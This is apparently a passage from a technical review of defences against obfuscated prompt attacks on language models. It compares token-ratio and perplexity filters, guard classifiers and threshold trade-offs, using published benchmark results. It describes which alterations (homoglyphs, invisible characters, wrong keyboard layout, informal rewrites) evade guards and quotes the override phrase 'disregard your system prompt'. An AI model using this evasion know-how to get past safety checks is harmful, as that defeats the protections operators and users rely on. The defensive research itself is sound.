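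Chiu's exact figures may be unreliable. A table in the same paper implies about 2.1 rather than 2.8 for Qwen2.5, and the Broken-Token threshold for Qwen 3, 2.69, falls between the two. The table also implies that GPT-2's tokenizer uses almost three tokens per character in Russian. This can't be right, because a Cyrillic letter has only two bytes and, according to the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*, takes at most two tokens when the tokenizer falls back on bytes. Still, an English threshold would almost certainly flag a lot of ordinary Chinese text.

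Zychlinski and Kainan solve this with a second tokenizer, from GPT-2, which was trained almost entirely on English text. It often splits a Chinese or Arabic character into several tokens. Decoding each token separately gives at least one character per token, usually a placeholder for the incomplete original, so the decoded pieces are longer in total than the text. For example, 你好吗 ("how are you" in Chinese) has three characters but takes six tokens, so its pieces add up to at least twice its length. The ratio of decoded length to original length is exactly 1 for plain English and for English in any of the five encodings. A program can therefore use the ratio to recognise Chinese and Arabic and avoid judging them by the English threshold.

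This leaves obfuscated Chinese and Arabic undetected. Zychlinski and Kainan excluded them because they had no concrete evidence that such attacks work. An operator with many Chinese users would need another detector for those prompts.

The second tokenizer could cause a new error with Unicode alterations, because GPT-2 also splits rare characters in English prompts. If an English message contains tag characters, its ratio rises above 1. A filter that exempts every message with a ratio above 1 from the threshold would then exempt this one because of its hidden text. It would be safer to identify the language from the visible letters and set a separate threshold for each language.

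Strings of letters and digits also cause false positives in English. *Rare Not Random*, a blog post by the maintainer of the code scanner Gitleaks, uses the same average, characters per token, to find leaked passwords and access keys in code. One 24-character key, for example, takes 22 tokens, or 1.1 characters per token. In a collection of strings from real software projects, a cut-off of 2.5 caught 98.6% of the passwords and keys, but only 57.3% of the flagged strings were secret. Skipping strings that contained ordinary words raised this to 80.4% but lowered the share caught to 95.8%.

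For a prompt detector, even the correctly identified keys would be false alarms, because a programmer who pastes one into a chat is careless rather than malicious. Error logs, checksums, product codes and tables of figures probably cause the same problem. According to Altıntaş and colleagues, GPT-4's tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of three digits, which keeps the average for a column of numbers at about three characters per token or lower. The Broken-Token paper gives no separate results for prompts that contain code or data, so an operator whose users are mostly programmers can't rely on its low false positive rates.

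### How does perplexity compare?

Perplexity is an older measure of strange text. A language model reads the prompt and estimates the probability of each token from the ones before it. For a prompt of n tokens, the calculation is:

log(perplexity) = −(1/n) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + … + log p(token n | all earlier tokens)]

If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Fluent text has a low perplexity, and gibberish has a high one.

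*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested perplexity filters against jailbreaks that end in 20 apparently random tokens, found by a program that searches for strings that stop a model from refusing. The filters caught at least 99% of these attacks with each of the five models used to calculate perplexity, but also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions.

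Zychlinski and Kainan conclude that characters per token detects obfuscation better than perplexity and takes less computation. They tried perplexity with three small models, and their plots show a large overlap between plain and encoded prompts. But they give no error rates for perplexity, so readers can't tell how much better their method is. The difference in computation depends on the system. Running a separate small model takes extra computation, but Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that the main model already calculates the token probabilities needed for perplexity when it processes a prompt.

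Perplexity and token count can give different results. A short, common word that is completely out of place raises perplexity without adding tokens. A zero-width space after every letter adds many tokens, but the pattern may soon become predictable to a model. This could explain why zero-width characters caused false alarms in one of the detectors Shill and Nandi tested, since such detectors treat predictable text as a sign that a machine wrote it.

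The two measures also make some of the same mistakes. The Gemini paper predicts that a perplexity filter will flag code, web addresses and mathematics, and *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) adds technical documentation, specialist jargon and text in several languages. Neither measure detects harmful content in fluent prose. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran a perplexity filter on 3,000 records of fluently written jailbreaks. The filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, although 346 of the attacks succeeded. Characters per token should fail in the same way, because a malicious request in plain English has the same average as any other English text.

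### A few altered letters in a long prompt

An average over a whole prompt hides small changes. If disguising one word in the King passage adds two tokens, the average falls from 4.79 to 4.72. It would take 82 extra tokens, or about 41 such words, to push the average below the threshold. A spammer who breaks up only the word "funding" would stay well above it.

A sliding window solves this by calculating the average for a few tokens at a time. Zychlinski and Kainan use windows of five tokens, starting with the first to the fifth, then the second to the sixth, and so on. In their example, the average drops below the threshold at a Base64 passage within a harmless text. They show only this example and don't report how often the method misses encoded passages or flags harmless ones.

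Short windows can easily cause false alarms. The token counts for the last two rows below are again illustrative, and spaces count as characters.

| Text | Characters | Tokens | Characters per token | Below 2.92? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King passage | 613 | 128 | 4.79 | No |
| King passage with one disguised word | 613 | 130 | 4.72 | No |
| " send the file" with a Cyrillic e | 14 | 5 | 2.8 | Yes |
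| "Is it 5 or 6?" | 13 | 8 | 1.6 | Yes (false alarm) |

The harmless question has a lower average than the disguised request because its words are short and each digit and punctuation mark takes its own token. In a long prompt, the surrounding text offsets such passages. A window is too short for this, so the same threshold will flag more ordinary text when applied to windows.

A longer prompt also gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. A text of 1,000 tokens contains 200 separate windows of five. If each window independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real windows are not independent, since a page of code may produce many false alarms and a page of prose none. The risk still grows with length.

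Jain and colleagues measured how many more false alarms a perplexity filter raises when it checks windows of ten tokens, with their own threshold, instead of the whole prompt. On average, the share of ordinary instructions flagged rose from 6.3% to 8.9%. It nearly tripled with one model, from 5.7% to 16.2%, and fell slightly with two others. Giving windows their own threshold can therefore avoid most of the extra false alarms, though not with every model. The window filter was also harder to evade. When the program that generated the attacks was also set to keep perplexity low, almost all of them passed the whole-prompt filter but only about 20% passed the window filter.

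The best window length depends on the length of the hidden passage. Jain and colleagues tried attacks of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, and windows of ten tokens worked best on average. A single disguised word may take only three or four tokens, so even a ten-token window would dilute it. A developer could reduce false alarms from short phrases such as "Is it 5 or 6?" by requiring several neighbouring windows to fall below the threshold, but this would miss most single disguised words.

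Jain and colleagues consider it unacceptable to reject every prompt that a perplexity filter flags, and suggest passing these prompts to other defences. The same approach suits characters per token. When a window falls below the threshold, the program can check its code points for invisible characters and mixed scripts. This check would flag a disguised "send" but not a question about the numbers 5 and 6.

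## Can a classifier learn to recognise obfuscated prompts?

Code-point rules and token averages measure how a text is written, so they can't distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one in the same odd spelling. A guard model might be able to. It is a classifier trained on labelled prompts and run separately from the model it protects. If its training examples include altered text, it can learn to recognise harmful content in that form too. In the published tests, this works fairly well for the kinds of alteration covered in training, but guards still miss more harmful prompts and wrongly flag more harmless ones when the text is altered.

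### How a guard model learns its labels

A developer usually starts with a small language model that has already learned from a large body of text, and then trains it further on prompts labelled "safe" or "unsafe". For each prompt, the model calculates a probability for each label. A program computes the error, called the loss, and adjusts the model to reduce it:

loss = −log p(correct label)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 90% and 2.30 if the probability is only 10%, so confident mistakes cause the largest adjustments.

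*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a guard of this kind for Russian and English. The guard has 0.6 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. It reads a fixed list of rules followed by the conversation, and answers with a single token, "safe" or "unsafe". Only this token and the marker that ends the answer count towards the training loss. The guard has no cleaner in front of it, so any resistance to obfuscation has to come from the model itself.

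The training set contains 464,092 examples, 58.5% of them safe. Where possible, the developers paired each harmful example with a harmless one on a related subject. Their Russian test sets use similar pairs, such as requests about drugs and requests about pharmacology. Without such pairs, a guard could learn to flag a subject instead of harmful intent.

### Why altered letters are unfamiliar

A guard learns about a word from the tokens in its training data. Replacing one letter with a look-alike splits a word such as "send" into several tokens, a combination that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text.

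Creanga and Dinu say their detector of AI-written text fails because look-alike characters turn common tokens into rare or unknown ones. Mady and colleagues found that all three tokenizers they checked split words containing look-alikes into smaller pieces instead of replacing them with a marker for unknown text. The remaining letters therefore still reach the model, which can learn to interpret the pieces during training.

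Unfamiliar tokens can raise or lower a detector's score, as they did in Shill and Nandi's tests, so the score alone doesn't show whether it was based on the text's meaning.

### Why harmless examples need altering too

The usual remedy is augmentation. A program copies labelled examples, alters the spelling of the copies, and adds them to the training set with the same labels. This needs no new labelling, and the labels stay correct as long as the text is still readable.

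It matters which examples the program alters. Suppose a training set has 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign prompts, all in ordinary letters:

| Altered copies added | Malicious | Benign | Share of altered prompts that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of malicious prompts only | 300 | 0 | 100% |
| Of both | 300 | 300 | 50% |

If every training prompt with odd characters is harmful, the model can label altered prompts correctly without using their content. Training rewards this shortcut as much as it rewards understanding the prompt. The resulting classifier would catch nearly all altered attacks in a test, but it would also flag harmless prompts that contain Greek symbols or badly copied text. If odd characters don't predict the label, the model can only reduce its loss by using the content.

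Each kind of alteration has to be balanced between harmless and malicious prompts. If the program added homoglyphs to both but zero-width characters only to malicious prompts, the model could still use the zero-width characters as a shortcut. The balance should also hold in each language. Otherwise, the model could learn that Cyrillic letters are harmless in Russian prompts but a sign of harm in English ones.

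Oblakov and colleagues altered both harmful and safe examples in eight ways, which added 38,729 training examples. Across all their augmentation, they added about 81 harmful requests for every 100 safe ones. They did not train a version with only the harmful examples altered, so we can't tell from their results how much the altered safe examples helped. The argument for including them rests mainly on the reasoning above.

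### HiveTraceGuard-Pro on ordinary and altered requests

The main test uses Russian requests. On unaltered text, the guard flagged 69 of 4,234 benign requests (1.6%) and missed 4.1% of the harmful ones. On altered text, it flagged 500 of 3,599 benign requests (13.9%) and missed 12.3% of the harmful ones.

The rise from 1.6% to 13.9% exaggerates the effect of the alterations, because the two sets of benign requests differ. The altered ones come from 450 originals that were evidently harder than average, since the guard flagged 5.3% of them even before they were altered. Compared with those originals, altered requests caused about two and a half times as many false alarms and three times as many misses. The results vary a lot between alterations:

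| Alteration | Used in training? | Benign requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the 450 benign originals and 345 harmful ones) | Yes | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| All lower case | No | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| All capitals | No | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Random capitals | Yes | 19.3% | 13.6% |
| Symbols inserted | Yes | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| Symbols in place of letters | Yes | 12.7% | 12.2% |
| Russian in Latin letters | Yes | 13.1% | 8.1% |
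| Wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 26.2% | 12.5% |
| Informal rewrite | No | 10.7% | 30.7% |

Most of these are ordinary edits to Russian text. The training set also had 6,479 examples with zero-width characters, but the developers never tested the guard on examples of this kind. The table is therefore evidence about how augmentation works in general, but it gives no error rate for invisible text.

The developers also built this test set and used it to decide which versions of the guard to keep, so they warn that the results may be optimistic. They kept another set of 156 Russian injection attempts aside until the guard was finished. The guard missed 9.0% of those, but the set has no benign requests, so it can't measure how often the guard wrongly flags them.

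### Other guards on the same requests

The same paper reports results for other companies' guards on these requests. This selection shows each guard's two error rates and its size in billions of parameters. The figures for HiveTraceGuard-Pro differ slightly from those above because a different test program produced them.

| Guard | Size | Benign flagged, unaltered | Benign flagged, altered | Harmful missed, unaltered | Harmful missed, altered |
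|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 | 2% | 13% | 5% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 0.6 | 7% | 12% | 14% | 21% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 8 | 3% | 5% | 8% | 15% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 8 | 3% | 3% | 10% | 21% |
| OpenGuardrails-Text-2510 | 15 | 1% | 3% | 32% | 40% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8 | 2% | 8% | 43% | 38% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12 | 7% | 24% | 38% | 16% |

HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed the fewest altered attacks, but Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B is arguably the better detector. It missed only two percentage points more of the attacks and raised well under half as many false positives, though it took about ten times as long per request. Of the two smallest guards, HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed far fewer attacks at nearly the same false positive rate. Its training method may explain this, but its developers also designed the test, which gave them an advantage. Each guard used its own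 standard threshold, so different thresholds could change the ranking.

Meta's Llama Guard 4 missed 38% of the harmful requests in ordinary Russian but only 16% of the same requests after they were distorted. It also flagged 24% of the altered benign requests, as one would expect from a guard that treats distorted text as suspicious, whatever caused the distortion. The benign requests in the altered set were also harder, which explains part of the increase in false alarms. That can't explain the drop in misses, because the harmful requests were altered copies of the same ones. A test containing only attacks would have made Llama Guard 4 look unusually robust to obfuscation.

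### The wrong keyboard layout

Russian speakers sometimes type with their keyboard set to English by mistake, which turns the greeting "привет" into "ghbdtn". Anyone who knows both layouts can recover the word, so the same substitution can disguise a harmful request. Because the mistake is common, a classifier that flags such text is likely to raise false alarms.

An early version of HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 67.5% of harmful requests in this form, although its training had included wrong-layout text. The program that altered the training examples had turned a few Russian letters into punctuation marks, while the program for the test left five of them unchanged and turned a sixth into a backtick. The developers made the training match the test and later changed how many examples of each alteration they used:

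| Version | Harmful requests missed | Benign requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 67.5% | Not reported |
| Last version before release | 6.1% | 35.8% |
| Released version | 12.5% | 26.2% |

Oblakov and colleagues point out that other things changed between these versions too, so the correction may not account for the whole improvement. The guard may also have improved more on the test than on what people actually type. On a standard Russian keyboard, the five letters share keys with punctuation marks, so the original training text was apparently closer to real typing mistakes than the test was.

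The released version's false positive rate of 26.2% is the highest for any alteration in the test. The developers could not simply fix this, because the change that reduced false positives by about ten percentage points also doubled the misses, as the last two rows show.

The same thing happened repeatedly in six later rounds of training. Three rounds added difficult examples of assistant replies, and each improved one error rate on obfuscated text but worsened the other. Another round, meant to reduce unnecessary blocking, lowered false alarms on wrong-layout requests from 26.2% to 22.2% and on a public set of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts from 61% to 20%. But misses on obfuscated attacks rose from 9.7% to 11.6%, so the developers rejected that round.

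They also considered training the small guard to copy the labels of a model with 32 billion parameters. In a sample of wrong-layout requests, the large model flagged 82.7% of the benign ones, while the small guard flagged 25.3%. Evidently, a large model without suitable training can do worse at this task than a small model with it.

All these versions had 0.6 billion parameters, so the developers can't tell whether the data or the model's size was the obstacle. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B's lower false positive rate on altered requests suggests that a better balance is possible.

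### Should the training text be cleaned?

A developer who cleans prompts before the guard reads them might want to clean the training examples the same way. Mady and colleagues tested this with their detector of AI-written text. They trained it on cleaned or uncleaned text, then used it with or without a cleaner. The table shows the share of AI-written texts it caught at a 1% false positive rate.

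| Training text | Text in use | All texts | Homoglyphs | Zero-width spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Uncleaned | 79.5% | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 94.5% | About 95% | About 95% |
| Uncleaned | Uncleaned | 93.8% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Uncleaned | Cleaned | 96.6% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

Cleaning the input text helped in both cases, but cleaning the training text removed useful examples. One of the training collections, RAID, contains many altered copies of the same texts, including texts written by people. When the cleaner reversed the homoglyphs, zero-width spaces and extra spaces, these copies became identical to the originals, and the program discarded them as duplicates. This reduced a sample of 1,892 texts to 1,223, a loss of 35.4%.

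The cleaned training set therefore had fewer examples and no homoglyphs or zero-width spaces, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. The small differences in the table are also uncertain, since each row comes from a single training run and three runs of one version differed by up to 10.7 percentage points. The advantage of 96.6% over 94.5% could be chance, but the drop to 11.1% and 1.1% is too large to be.

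For a prompt detector, it seems safest to keep altered examples uncleaned in the training set and still clean the text in use. The training is then a second defence against characters that the cleaner doesn't cover. The experiment used English text and a different task, but any training set with altered copies would lose duplicates if it were cleaned.

Training on more altered examples did not help much. Using all of RAID, about six times as much text, raised the share caught on RAID's own test by 0.55 percentage points but lowered it by 3.4 points on texts from another collection.

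### Chinese characters built from look-alike parts

Most of this evidence concerns alphabets, where an alteration affects one letter. A Chinese character has visible parts that a writer can separate or replace. For example, 加 ("add") can become 力口, two ordinary Chinese characters, or カロ, two Japanese letters that look almost the same.

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, could still moderate Chinese posts written in this way. None was a specialised guard. Each model labelled the original and the altered version of the same post, which gave 176,916 pairs of answers. People could easily read the altered forms. Two annotators each saw 572 of them without context and identified the original character 99% of the time.

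The alterations raised the miss rate by 6.1 percentage points and the false positive rate by 4.7. The models' labels also changed more often than these averages suggest. The models kept only 75.7% of the labels that had been correct for the original post, but accuracy fell by only 5.0 points because some wrong labels became correct.

The researchers also altered different parts of each post. They marked the words that determined the label, such as an insult or the name of the group it targeted, and altered only those words, only the rest, or both:

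| Part altered | Drop in accuracy | Correct labels kept |
|---|---|---|
| Key words | 4.4 points | 77.3% |
| Everything else | 2.1 points | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 points | 68.3% |

Altering only the key words affected accuracy more than altering only the rest, but false alarms rose by similar amounts (5.1 and 4.8 points). The models may partly treat unusual writing as a sign of harm, although they could also have misread the harmless words. Wang and colleagues warn against using odd characters as evidence of harm, since dialect, creative typography and mixed scripts can look the same.

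Simple fixes had little effect. Adding a warning about disguised characters to the prompt raised the share of correct labels kept from 76.2% to 77.6% for text with foreign look-alikes, and from 83.6% to 84.6% for text with separated parts. Showing the post as an image helped with the look-alikes (80.7%) but not with the separated parts (78.1%). Only 10 of the 12 models could read images. Telling a general model what to expect is therefore not enough to make it a reliable detector of altered Chinese.

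The posts were difficult to label even in their original form. Two annotators agreed only modestly before resolving their differences, and the models labelled about 65% of the originals correctly in a balanced subset. The changes between paired versions are more reliable than the absolute error rates.

### Can the tokenizer be hardened?

A developer can change a classifier's tokenizer so that it breaks fewer words, instead of training the classifier to read broken ones. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the documentation for a small classifier of injections and jailbreaks, reports a modified tokenizer that resists fragmented tokens and inserted whitespace. Meta claims this resistance as a feature of the design, but the published scores don't measure it separately.

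At a false positive rate of 1%, the new classifier caught 97.5% of English jailbreaks on Meta's private test, compared with 21.2% for its predecessor. But Meta attributes the improvement to a change in how it calculates the loss, and gives no separate figures for altered prompts. To show what the tokenizer contributes, Meta would have to train the same classifier with the old and new tokenizers and compare them on altered attacks and altered benign prompts.

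Independent tests don't settle the matter either. Prompt Guard 2 came close to last among the 35 guards that Oblakov and colleagues ranked, but most of their tests cover harmful content in general, and Meta designed the classifier to flag explicit attempts to override instructions. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) includes it in a comparison that uses homoglyph and zero-width attacks, but testing the finished classifier can't isolate the effect of its tokenizer.

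Prompt Guard 2 also reads at most 512 tokens at a time, and Meta advises splitting longer prompts. Alterations can push a prompt over this limit. If homoglyphs raise the token count by half, as they did in the study by Cui and colleagues, a 400-token prompt grows to 600. Developers should let the segments overlap so that the split doesn't cut an instruction in two.

### Alterations that the training left out

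Mady and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a guard trained on several alterations does not learn a general skill, such as reading through odd spelling, that also works on new ones. They cleaned one model's training text, which removed three of RAID's twelve kinds of attack and left the other nine. When both were tested without a cleaner, this model caught almost no texts with zero-width spaces, while a model that had trained on such texts caught 73.8%.

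The Russian guard showed a similar pattern. In an earlier round of development, removing wrong-layout examples from the training data raised the miss rate on such requests from 35.7% to 62.6%, even though other alterations remained. The mismatch of a few letters in the early version suggests that even a variant of a familiar alteration can cause problems.

The results were more mixed for the three alterations used only in the test. Text in lower case caused almost no extra errors, but lower case barely disguises a prompt. Text in capitals increased misses only slightly, perhaps because the training included random capitals, but it more than tripled the false alarms. The informal rewrite had by far the highest miss rate, at 30.7%, but it changes the wording as well as the characters, so this result is weaker evidence about Unicode.

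Training therefore seems to make a classifier robust, at best, to alterations similar to those in its training examples. A good result on familiar alterations, like the one Górski and colleagues' classifier achieved on homoglyphs, is weak evidence that a guard could handle unfamiliar ones such as variation selectors.

A developer can check whether a guard copes with unfamiliar characters by leaving one family of characters out of the training set and then testing the guard on malicious and benign prompts that contain it. If the guard fails, adding examples of that family may help, but the guard could still fail on the next unfamiliar family. For invisible characters, a rule based on Unicode's Default_Ignorable_Code_Point property generalises better, because it covers characters that no training example contained. Training is more useful for alterations that no simple rule can reverse, such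 as misspellings and informal wording.

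## How should missed attacks be weighed against false alarms?

A detector that flags more of the altered prompts usually flags more harmless text too. How many false alarms an operator should accept depends on how rare attacks are, how much damage a missed one does, and what the application does with a flagged message.

### Moving the threshold

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, show the trade-off with Meta's first Prompt Guard, the predecessor of the classifier with the modified tokenizer. It gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1 and normally flags anything above 0.5. They tried two higher thresholds on about 24,000 English prompts:

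| Threshold | Attacks missed | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77.2% | 2.9% |
| 0.999 | 83.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.99988 | 87.2% | 1.0% |

The highest threshold removed about two thirds of the false alarms, but the share of attacks caught fell from 22.8% to 12.8%. On its own test, Meta had reported catching 71% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Operators therefore can't rely on error rates from a developer's documentation and have to measure them on text similar to what their users write.

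To set a threshold, an operator can score a large sample of harmless prompts and decide what share of them the detector may flag. With 10,000 prompts and a limit of 1%, the threshold is the 101st highest score, because exactly 100 prompts score above it if there are no ties. The operator should then check the rate on a second sample. Jacob and colleagues chose their thresholds on the same prompts they used for the results, and acknowledge that they should have used separate ones.

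The sample of benign prompts also has to be large. *PVDetector* (2026), which presents a detector for single-purpose AI agents, uses only 100 benign queries to set its threshold for a 1% false-alarm limit. If a detector flags one of 100 benign prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate (roughly, the range of true rates compatible with the result) runs from 0.2% to 5.4%.

### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

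Suppose an application receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are obfuscated attacks. The operator can choose between two invented detectors, a broad one that flags a lot and a narrow one that flags little:

| | Broad detector | Narrow detector |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.01% |
| Attacks caught | 950 | 800 |
| Attacks missed | 50 | 200 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | About 100 |
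| Precision | 8.7% | 89% |

The broad detector's false positive rate sounds low, but 1% of 999,000 harmless prompts is more than ten times the number of attacks it catches. The general formula, where *a* is the share of prompts that are attacks, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate, is:

precision = (a × r) / (a × r + (1 − a) × f)

When attacks are rare, precision depends mainly on the ratio of the share of interactions that are attacks to the false positive rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which discusses defences against AI-generated deception, gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and has a 1% false positive rate. Its precision is 47.6% if one interaction in 100 is an attack, but 8.3% if one in 1,000 is. In the second case, lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% raises precision to 47.4%. Operators rarely know the true share of attacks,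 so the paper recommends calculating precision for a range of plausible shares. This is good advice for hidden characters, since their share of attacks on language models is unknown.

Precision also depends on which harmless inputs the test includes. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests a detector on records of what AI agents did, with attacks making up 2% of the records. The detector's precision was 11.7% when all the other records were ordinary, but 3.9% when they all looked like attacks. With a mixture of the two, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every attack it caught.

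### Putting a price on each error

The simplest way to compare detectors is to give each error a cost:

expected cost = (missed attacks × cost of a miss) + (false alarms × cost of a false alarm)

If a false alarm costs one unit, the two invented detectors compare as follows:

| Cost of a missed attack | Broad detector | Narrow detector | No detector | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9,995 | 120 | 100 | No detector |
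| 10 | 10,490 | 2,100 | 10,000 | Narrow |
| 500 | 34,990 | 100,100 | 500,000 | Broad |

The broad detector catches 150 more attacks but raises about 9,890 more false alarms, so it is better only if a missed attack does more harm than about 66 false alarms. If a missed attack does only as much harm as 10 false alarms, the broad detector is slightly worse than using no detector. If the million prompts contained 100 attacks instead of 1,000, the break-even point would rise to about 660 false alarms per missed attack.

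The narrow detector is also better than any that Jacob and colleagues tested. Their best detector, a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters, caught fewer than half of the attacks at the lowest false positive rate they tried. The table applies their rates to the same million prompts. The last column shows how many false alarms the operator avoids for each additional missed attack, compared with the row above.

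| False positive rate | Attacks caught, of 1,000 | False alarms | Precision | False alarms avoided per extra miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 948 | 9,990 | 8.7% | |
| 0.5% | 878 | 4,995 | 15% | 71 |
| 0.1% | 653 | 999 | 40% | 18 |
| 0.05% | 475 | About 500 | 49% | 3 |

If a missed attack does as much harm as 50 false alarms, the operator should accept the first reduction, which avoids 71 false alarms per extra miss, but not the next, which avoids only 18. An operator who demanded the highest precision would choose the last row and miss more than half of the attacks. The figures apply to English prompt injections, not to hidden characters, but the calculation works for any detector with a threshold.

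Most operators can only guess how many times worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. A rough guess is often enough, because the broad detector is the better choice whenever that ratio is above 66. The ratio can also differ within one application. In a banking example from *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, more false alarms may be justified when an alarm prompts a callback before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call.

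### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

Shire and Kim built PIDS-Bench to measure misses and false alarms together. They trained three detectors: one that counts words and word pairs, and two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They compared these with two injection detectors from the companies ProtectAI and deepset, and with two of Meta's safety classifiers.

The benchmark has an ordinary test set of 3,918 prompts, a set of 405 obfuscated attacks drawn from it, and 1,472 difficult benign prompts. These benign prompts discuss topics like system prompts, security rules and role-play without trying to override instructions. Shire and Kim took 872 of them from public collections and wrote the other 600.

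The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is high only if both are high. All the detectors used a fixed threshold of 0.5 except Llama Guard, which used its built-in decision rule.

| Detector | F1, ordinary test | Obfuscated attacks missed | Difficult benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.97 | 3.5% | 40.9% |
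| DistilBERT | 0.98 | 1.2% | 47.0% |
| DeBERTa | 0.99 | 1.3% | 38.3% |
| ProtectAI | 0.90 | 9.4% | 21.6% |
| deepset | 0.80 | 3.0% | 80.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.54 | 67.7% | 15.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.57 | 51.6% | 18.0% |

The three detectors with the best F1 scores flagged between 38% and 47% of the difficult benign prompts. For example, the word-count detector gave a score of 0.72 to a question about why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky.

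The first three detectors' results on obfuscated attacks look good, but Shire and Kim give a single figure for homoglyphs, zero-width characters and leetspeak together, so a detector could do badly on one of them without the table showing it. They also trained their own three detectors on data containing the same kinds of alteration.

The obfuscated set contains no benign prompts, so it can't show whether a detector flags anything with odd characters, as Llama Guard 4 seemed to do with Russian text. There is some sign of this here too, since three detectors caught a larger share of the obfuscated attacks than of the attacks in the ordinary test: ProtectAI's (90.6% against 85.8%), deepset's and Llama Guard. But the obfuscated attacks are a selection of those in the ordinary test, and they may be easier to catch for other reasons, such as their wording. Prompt Guard 2, the classifier with the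 modified tokenizer, caught 32.4% of the obfuscated attacks and 36.9% of all attacks in the ordinary test, so obfuscation can't be the main reason for its misses.

### Can a different threshold fix this?

Shire and Kim trained each of their three detectors five times, changing only the training program's random choices. For each version, they tried thresholds from 0 to 1. None gave an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test while flagging at most 10% of the difficult benign prompts from public collections.

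| Detector | Threshold chosen in the five runs | Lowest share flagged with F1 of at least 0.95, average | The same, in individual runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.518 each time | 24.1% | 24.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.112 to 0.664 | 27.7% | 12.3% to 38.8% |
| DeBERTa | 0.010 to 0.904 | 22.6% | 15.0% to 31.1% |

The second column shows the threshold with the best F1 on a separate validation set. For DeBERTa, this threshold varied over almost the entire range across five versions with the same training data and settings. An operator who retrains a detector should therefore set the threshold again. The variation did limited harm because F1 hardly changes over a wide range of thresholds and the five versions made similar numbers of errors.

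Moving the threshold helps so little because few of the difficult benign prompts get middling scores. In one run, DeBERTa scored 32.1% of them at 0.9 or higher and 62.8% at 0.1 or lower. A threshold high enough to pass the first group would also pass many attacks.

The result is less discouraging for an operator who can accept more misses. At its standard threshold, ProtectAI's detector flagged only 8.3% of the difficult prompts from public collections, with an F1 of 0.90. The required F1 of 0.95 is also somewhat arbitrary, because 53% of the prompts in the ordinary test are attacks. If only one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, DeBERTa's precision would be 7.0% at the thresholds that gave it an F1 of 0.99.

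Shire and Kim also tried adding 419 difficult benign prompts to the training data. DeBERTa's false alarm rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on prompts they had written themselves, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. The added prompts resembled the ones Shire and Kim had written. A developer who trains a guard on artificially altered benign text could likewise see false alarms disappear in tests but continue in use.

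### The false alarms that PIDS-Bench does not measure

The difficult benign prompts in PIDS-Bench are hard to classify because of their subject and sentence structure. Shire and Kim selected the public ones by topic and wrote the others on eight themes, and neither process involved unusual characters. Some of the public prompts may contain an emoji or a Greek letter, but the benchmark doesn't report results for them separately. It therefore gives no false positive rate for joiners in Persian words, mathematical letters or badly copied text. The ordinary benign prompts are even less likely to contain stray characters, because GPT-4o-mini rewrote them all.

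The benchmark also contains only single messages in English, and its attackers don't adapt to the detector. An attacker who can see which prompts a detector blocks could try other alterations until one gets through, so miss rates against such an attacker are probably higher than those in the table.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) includes a small test of harmless text in several languages. The paper covers AI agents that shop and pay for a user, and one part of its defence scans sellers' text for instructions to the agent. The test used 50 samples, including product descriptions, emoji-heavy reviews, software documentation, and text in Spanish, French, German and Hebrew. The scanner wrongly blocked six (12%). Two of the six were Hebrew policy texts containing words such as "must", two contained program code, and two were tutorials with numbered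 steps.

The 95% confidence interval for this 12% runs from 5.6% to 23.8%. A true rate of one in 17 would fit the result, and so would one in five. The results for individual languages are even less certain. Louck and colleagues don't say how many of the 50 samples were in Hebrew, so the second and third rows below assume ten samples of each kind:

| Harmless samples flagged | Measured rate | 95% confidence interval |
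|---|---|---|
| 6 of 50 (the whole test) | 12% | 5.6% to 23.8% |
| 2 of 10 (Hebrew, assumed) | 20% | 5.7% to 51.0% |
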